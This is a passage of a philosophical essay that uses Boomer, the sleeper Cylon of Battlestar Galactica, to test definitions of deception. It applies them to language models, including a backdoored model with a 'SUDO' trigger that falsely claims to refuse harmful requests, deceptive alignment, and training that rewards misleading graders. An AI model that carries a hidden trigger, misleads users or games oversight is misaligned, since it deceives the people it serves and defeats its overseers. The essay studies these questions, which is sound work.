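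The traditional definition, which the encyclopedia labels D1, supports their view. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Carson's version, D2, is slightly broader because it requires only that you don't believe the thing is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He has deceived her under Carson's definition but not under the traditional one.

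Neither definition applies to Boomer at the Academy, because she believes what she says. The difference between them could matter by the time she demands Baltar's blood test, when she is no longer sure that she's human but hasn't concluded that she's a Cylon. If she had set out to convince Tyrol then that she was human, Carson would say she had deceived him.

### The argument that Boomer deceives no one

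The case for clearing Boomer goes like this:

1. To deceive someone, you must intend to give them a belief that you don't hold yourself.
2. What counts is your state of mind when you speak.
3. When Boomer says that she was born on Troy, she believes it.
4. So she doesn't deceive anyone by saying it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but there's something to say against each of them.

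Alfred Mele denies that deceiving someone requires intending to deceive them. In his encyclopedia entry on self-deception, he notes that people say things like "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car", where "deceived" just means "mistaken". Deceiving someone can therefore simply mean causing them to make a mistake. He gives the example of a father who misreads an encyclopedia article and tells his child something false. Mele thinks the father has deceived the child in one legitimate sense of the word.

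This is weak evidence about the active verb, because someone who says "unless I am deceived" isn't suggesting that anybody deceived him. The broad sense also covers far too many people. Adama, Tyrol and any clerk who copied "Troy" onto Boomer's file would have deceived somebody about her. Chisholm and Feehan's definition is broader still, because it includes unintentionally allowing a person to go on believing something false. That would make nearly everyone who served with her a deceiver. People can use the word this way, but then calling Boomer a deceiver doesn't distinguish her from her friends.

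### Fireflies

Biologists have a better reason to drop intention from the definition of deception. They describe many animals as deceptive, though most of them probably can't form intentions about what others believe. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of *Photinus* males with the signal of a *Photinus* female, then eat the males that fly down to mate. The hog-nosed snake plays dead when a predator comes near.

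Biologists who define deception without referring to intentions need another way to distinguish it from accident. One proposal, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms made precise in his 2010 book *Signals*, is that a misleading signal is deceptive if sending it systematically benefits the sender. Another is that a behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, meaning roughly that it has survived because it misled others in the past. A low-ranking monkey that gives a false leopard alarm to keep a new male out of the group is deceptive under both proposals, but one that gives the alarm because it mistook a bush for a leopard is not.

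People may also deceive in this way. Women in Renaissance Italy enlarged their pupils with belladonna drops to look beautiful. One explanation of why this worked is that large pupils are a sign of sexual arousal, so men thought the women were attracted to them. If so, the women got what they wanted through a false impression they didn't know they were giving. This wasn't an accident, because the fashion would have died out if it hadn't worked.

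Boomer seems to fit this pattern even better. Steffi's mistake about Friday has no function, whereas Boomer's memory of Troy exists because it misleads people. But it's less clear that Boomer herself is being deceptive. When she answers the instructor, she does what honest people do when asked about their childhood, and the function of that is to inform. The memory has the function of misleading, and she didn't put it there.

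The crew's false belief about Boomer benefits the Cylons by giving them an agent on *Galactica*. It also gives Boomer a career and a lover, but her false memories don't exist for that purpose, and the arrangement eventually gets her killed. When a firefly lures a male with a false mating signal, no designer planned the trick, so if anyone deceives him, it's the firefly. On a functional definition, it's fair to call Boomer's cover story deceptive too, but because she has designers, the definition doesn't settle whether she or they are doing the deceiving.

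### An intention she once had

The premise that only your present state of mind counts in deciding whether you deceive someone is false as a general rule. Suppose a woman posts a forged letter on Monday, then hits her head on Tuesday and forgets it. The letter arrives on Wednesday and the reader believes it. She has deceived him, even though she no longer intends to and might believe the letter herself if he showed it to her.

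This is a serious objection in the version of the story Moore planned. In his series bible, Sharon boards the transport at Troy "fully aware of her mission and her nature" and loses that knowledge during the nap. If her mission included passing as human, she had the required intention when she boarded, and the crew later came to believe what she had wanted them to.

However, Moore doesn't say whether Sharon knew the cover program was about to take over. She may have expected to spend the next few years lying in the ordinary way. In that case she intended the result, but it came about by a route she hadn't planned. In a well-known example of Chisholm's, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so agitated that he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't kill him intentionally. If Sharon didn't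 know about the program, she is in much the same position.

If she did know and agreed to it, she is like the woman with the letter, and it's reasonable to say that she deceived the crew. But she deceived them by boarding the transport, not by anything she said at the Academy. This also assumes that the person who boarded is the same person who got off, which is doubtful if memory is what makes someone the same person over time.

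### What if part of her knows?

The remaining premise is that Boomer believes what she says. If Six is right that Boomer knows deep down that she's a Cylon, Boomer may be saying something she believes to be false whenever she mentions Troy.

Jessica Pepp discusses a similar conflict in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*. A British professor judges from the evidence that foreign degrees are as good as British ones, but her hiring decisions show that deep down she believes British degrees are better. To fend off budget cuts, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. Pepp thinks she is being untruthful, even though she is saying what she believes deep down. The example suggests that whether a speaker is truthful depends on what she consciously judges to be true.

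Boomer, by contrast, says what she consciously thinks, and any contrary belief she has is buried. Pepp briefly considers a similar case, in which the professor tells the newspaper that the degrees are equally good. It would seem wrong to call the professor untruthful, whatever she believed deep down. By the same reasoning, Boomer is truthful even if Six is right.

Pepp doesn't think conscious judgement is the whole answer. In another of her examples, Sue sees a man on the bus with a bag of beach gear and decides he's skipping work. Later she tells her boss that her rival Tom has gone to the beach, although she has just seen Tom at his desk. The man on the bus was Tom, returning the gear to a colleague. So in a sense Sue believes, of Tom, that he has gone to the beach, but she is obviously still lying.

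Something similar could happen to Boomer without any hidden knowledge. Suppose she decides that whoever blew up the water tanks is a Cylon. That person is Boomer, so in a sense she believes, of herself, that she's a Cylon. If she tells Tyrol that she isn't one, she's still being honest, because she doesn't know she's the bomber.

In *The Plan*, by contrast, Cavil switches on Boomer's knowledge of what she is, and she becomes fully conscious of it. If she told a deckhand in that state that she was born on Troy, she would be lying by any of the definitions above. An hour later, with that knowledge switched off again, she could tell him the same thing sincerely.

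### The forged letter

A messenger brings the commander of a castle a letter ordering him, in the king's name, to surrender. The messenger doesn't know that an enemy forged it. When the commander hesitates, the messenger swears that the letter is genuine, and the commander believes him and opens the gates. The messenger said something false, but the forger, not the messenger, deceived the commander, partly by using the messenger's sincerity.

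I think the same description fits Boomer best. She misleads the crew, and the Cylons deceive them through her. The Cylons fit the traditional definition, since they know that she isn't human and intend people to think she is. They also fit a stricter definition by James Mahon, given in the encyclopedia, which requires the deceiver to bring about evidence that leads the victim to the false belief. The Cylons' evidence is Boomer herself, a grieving young woman who clearly means what she says. They don't need to make a statement of their own, just as in Immanuel Kant's example you can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though you were going on holiday.

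Mahon's requirement also bears on whether the Cylons deceive Boomer. In the encyclopedia's example, Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on his brain. Andrew hasn't deceived Ben, because he didn't give him any evidence. It would have been deception if Andrew had written a book purporting to prove that there were vampires, and Ben had read it and believed it. The cover program resembles the brain surgery, but it also works partly like the book, because it gives Boomer memories of a childhood and she concludes from them that she had one. So the Cylons probably deceive her about her childhood. They also removed her knowledge of her mission, which Mahon would call keeping her in ignorance.

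The messenger can at least say who gave him the letter, and the commander can examine the seal, but Boomer can't say where her memories came from because she believes she lived them.

### Innocent agency

The legal doctrine of innocent agency covers people who commit crimes through someone who doesn't know what is happening. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of a guide to the federal criminal code, illustrates it with the 1840 English case of *Michael*. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but a five-year-old boy found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder.

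The guide also gives an example of fraud in which someone posts a fraudulent order for goods and sends an unwitting person to collect them. The sender's deception and the other person's collection of the goods together make up one offence, and the sender is guilty of it. Boomer does more than this courier, because the crew believe what she herself says. But the principle also covers cases in which the innocent person performs the entire act, such as unknowingly carrying drugs into the country.

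Glanville Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stresses that someone who uses an innocent agent to commit a crime isn't an accessory, since the agent has committed no crime. In the same way, the Cylons are themselves deceiving people, rather than helping Boomer to do so.

*§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability* states the American version of the rule, which applies to anyone who uses "a non-human agent or a non-culpable human agent" to commit a crime. *Galactica*'s crew disagree about whether Boomer is a person or a machine, but under this rule they wouldn't have to settle that before blaming the Cylons.

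Under the Australian code, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant intentionally brought about what the agent did, but not that the agent was innocent. So the case against the Cylons would survive even if part of Boomer knew, though the case against Boomer would then be a separate matter.

This is only an analogy. Courts developed the doctrine to decide whom to punish, and it can't settle what "deceive" means. But it does show that we can sensibly say one person did something through another person's honest act.

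### Makers who are dead, or who never meant it

It would make little difference if every Cylon who worked on the cover program had died before Boomer reached *Galactica*. A man who forges a will, hides it in a desk and dies has deceived his family if they later find it and believe it. It would be odd to say he *is deceiving* them, but their false belief still comes from his plan.

The question is harder if nobody planned to mislead anyone. The Cylons can copy memories from one Eight to another, as they did for Athena. Imagine that a fault during resurrection replaces another Eight's memories with Boomer's. She wanders into a refugee camp and sincerely says that she was born on Troy, and everyone believes her. She says and thinks the same things as Boomer, and the people around her are just as wrong. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception, because nobody intended it, nor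 does a functional definition, because the memories aren't there to mislead. Only a definition by effect counts it as deception. Innocent agency doesn't apply either, because nobody intentionally made her claim to be from Troy.

The Cylons might still be to blame. Mele notes that we often hold people responsible for deceiving others unintentionally, for instance when they should have checked the facts more carefully. Someone who doesn't count this as deceiving can still hold them responsible for misleading. If the Cylons knew that their equipment sometimes mixed up memories and kept using it, they were careless. If they then found out about the Eight in the camp and left her there because she might be useful, they would be intentionally letting people go on believing something false, which Chisholm and Feehan call deceiving by omission.

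Suppose, as an intermediate case, that the fault occurs often and produces many Eights with scrambled memories. Humans detect most of them, but the few whose memories happen to form a convincing human life survive. The Cylons copy whichever ones return with useful information, without asking why they succeed. After enough rounds, nearly all of the Eights have convincing human memories. The memories are now there because they fool people, though nobody intended this. This is deception under the functional definition but not the traditional one. Some people fear that AI training could produce a deceptive model in a fairly similar way.

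### Definitions for AI

Researchers who study deception in language models are similarly divided over whether to define it by its effects or by the beliefs and intentions behind it.

Peter Park and colleagues (2024) defined deception by its effect. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, summarises their definition as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. It doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own, and the team's examples range from bluffing in games to flattery. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly calls a signal deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change what the receiver does in the signaller's favour. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures deception by how far a conversation leaves the listener with false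 beliefs. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than four earlier ones.

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in terms of intention. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the definition, a system S deceives a target T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the claim and it's false, and S doesn't believe the claim is true. Under this definition, Boomer doesn't deceive the Academy about being human, because she believes it herself. She meets the other conditions, since she intentionally gets the Academy to admit her and it falsely believes she is human.

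Ward's definition uses an AI system's behaviour to determine what it believes. (This makes it "functional" in a different sense from the biologists', who mean what a behaviour is for.) *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* adapts the definition to algorithms by testing whether an algorithm operates as though the claim were true. If the poisoned model whose trigger is "SUDO" tells users that it always refuses harmful requests, and they believe it, this counts as deception because the model doesn't operate that way when the trigger appears. The test gives an awkward answer for Boomer, because she operates as though she were human on duty but not on the night of the water tanks.

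*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a related view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. According to the paper, this is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. Prediction can go wrong even with a human-seeming mind. Until Boomer shoots Adama, you could predict nearly everything she does by assuming that she thinks she's a loyal officer.

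Other recent work defines deception more strictly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that an agent deceives only if it misleads another with false information while privately representing the truth accurately. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the standard philosophical view that deception is intentional, and points out that role play, simple error and accidental misleading can produce falsehoods without an intent to deceive.

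The strictest notion is "deceptive alignment", the danger that Hubinger distinguishes from model poisoning. He and his colleagues introduced it in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only to protect a goal of its own. To do this, it must care about what happens after its next update, understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Athena could meet conditions like these, but Boomer the pilot couldn't, because she doesn't know that anybody made her.

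The table applies these definitions to Boomer's claim that she was born on Troy and to the poisoned model's claim that it always refuses harmful requests.

| Definition | Does Boomer deceive? | Does the poisoned model deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes, if the Cylons' purpose counts as the outcome pursued | Yes, if the attacker's purpose counts |
| *AI Deception* | Yes, if the Cylons benefit as the signaller | Yes, if the attacker does |
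| Ward and colleagues | No, because she believes it | Depends on what its behaviour shows that it believes |
| *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* | Depends on whether her blackouts count | Yes |
| *Lessons from a Chimp* | No | Only if tests show that it represents the truth |
| Deceptive alignment | No | No, unless it also understands its training and has a goal to protect |

In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher avoids some of this difficulty by sorting robotic deception according to what the false signal is about. A robot may misrepresent the outside world, appear to have an inner state that it lacks, or conceal one that it has. Boomer's story about Troy misrepresents the world, and her ordinary human manner conceals what she is. We can classify both without knowing whether she is aware of either.

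### Whose deception is it?

Shkolnikov mainly complains that researchers infer too much from output that looks deceptive. He imagines a machine that flips two coins to fill in the sentences "I will/will not trade on insider information" and "I will/will not admit this to the user". A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. The coins have nothing to do with each other or with the user's beliefs, but anyone who looked only at those runs might call the machine deceitful.

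He suggests a better test. Suppose a model trades on inside information and then denies it. It might be lying to protect its gains, or it might just tend to give false answers. To tell which, you can check whether it also falsely *admits* to trades it never made, which would gain it nothing. If it favours only the profitable falsehood, the advantage of misleading someone is probably part of the cause. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without this kind of cause. But in other experiments, what the listener knew could affect whether the model preferred a deceptive answer.

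Even that wouldn't show that the deception began with the model. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script in a certain situation. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. He puts the sleeper-agent experiments in this category, since the researchers supplied the strategy.

This is close to the division between Boomer and the Cylons, and it works well for a model that somebody has poisoned. The attacker knows what the trigger does and intends users to trust the model anyway, so the attacker deceives them through the model. It works less well when nobody intended the result. If training rewards answers that mislead the people grading them, a model may learn to mislead, even though the developers didn't want this and the model may not know it is doing so. That is like the Eights whom the Cylons copied without asking why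 they did so well. A functional definition is useful here because it can count the behaviour as deceptive without inventing an intention for anybody. The developers may still be responsible, as careless people are when they mislead others.

### What an interrogator could find out

The choice of definition also affects how you look for deception. A lie detector, whether for people or for models, is meant to detect a conflict between what the subject says and what it believes. Shkolnikov, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that researchers should evaluate lie detectors on models that demonstrably hold information contradicting what they say. That's sensible for a lie detector, but it means that a detector could pass every such evaluation and still clear Boomer, because she believes she was born on Troy when she says so.

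Pressing the subject harder doesn't necessarily help, since the number of Cylons Boomer gave Baltar under threat may have been a guess. Shkolnikov describes a similar problem with models. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks what the number was, and the model outputs 7. If the user returns to exactly the same point and asks again, the model may output 4. It hadn't chosen either number beforehand, so its answer can't be a report of an earlier choice.

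Defining deception by its effects doesn't give you a way to detect it either. To measure how many false beliefs Boomer causes, you have to already know that she isn't human. The definition works well for studying models in experiments where the researchers know the truth, but it wouldn't have helped *Galactica*'s crew identify her.

Evidence that doesn't depend on what Boomer believes would have helped, such as Baltar's blood test or the testimony of a guard who had watched her on the night of the bombing. With an AI model, an investigator can examine its weights or run it on many inputs and see what it does. These methods show that what the subject says about itself is false, but not that anyone has deceived anyone. The investigator can then ask whether the subject knew and who made it that way.

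Questioning Boomer in the week after her first blackout could still have been of some use. She could honestly have denied being a Cylon, but if an investigator had asked what she knew about the missing detonators, she would have had to confess or lie.
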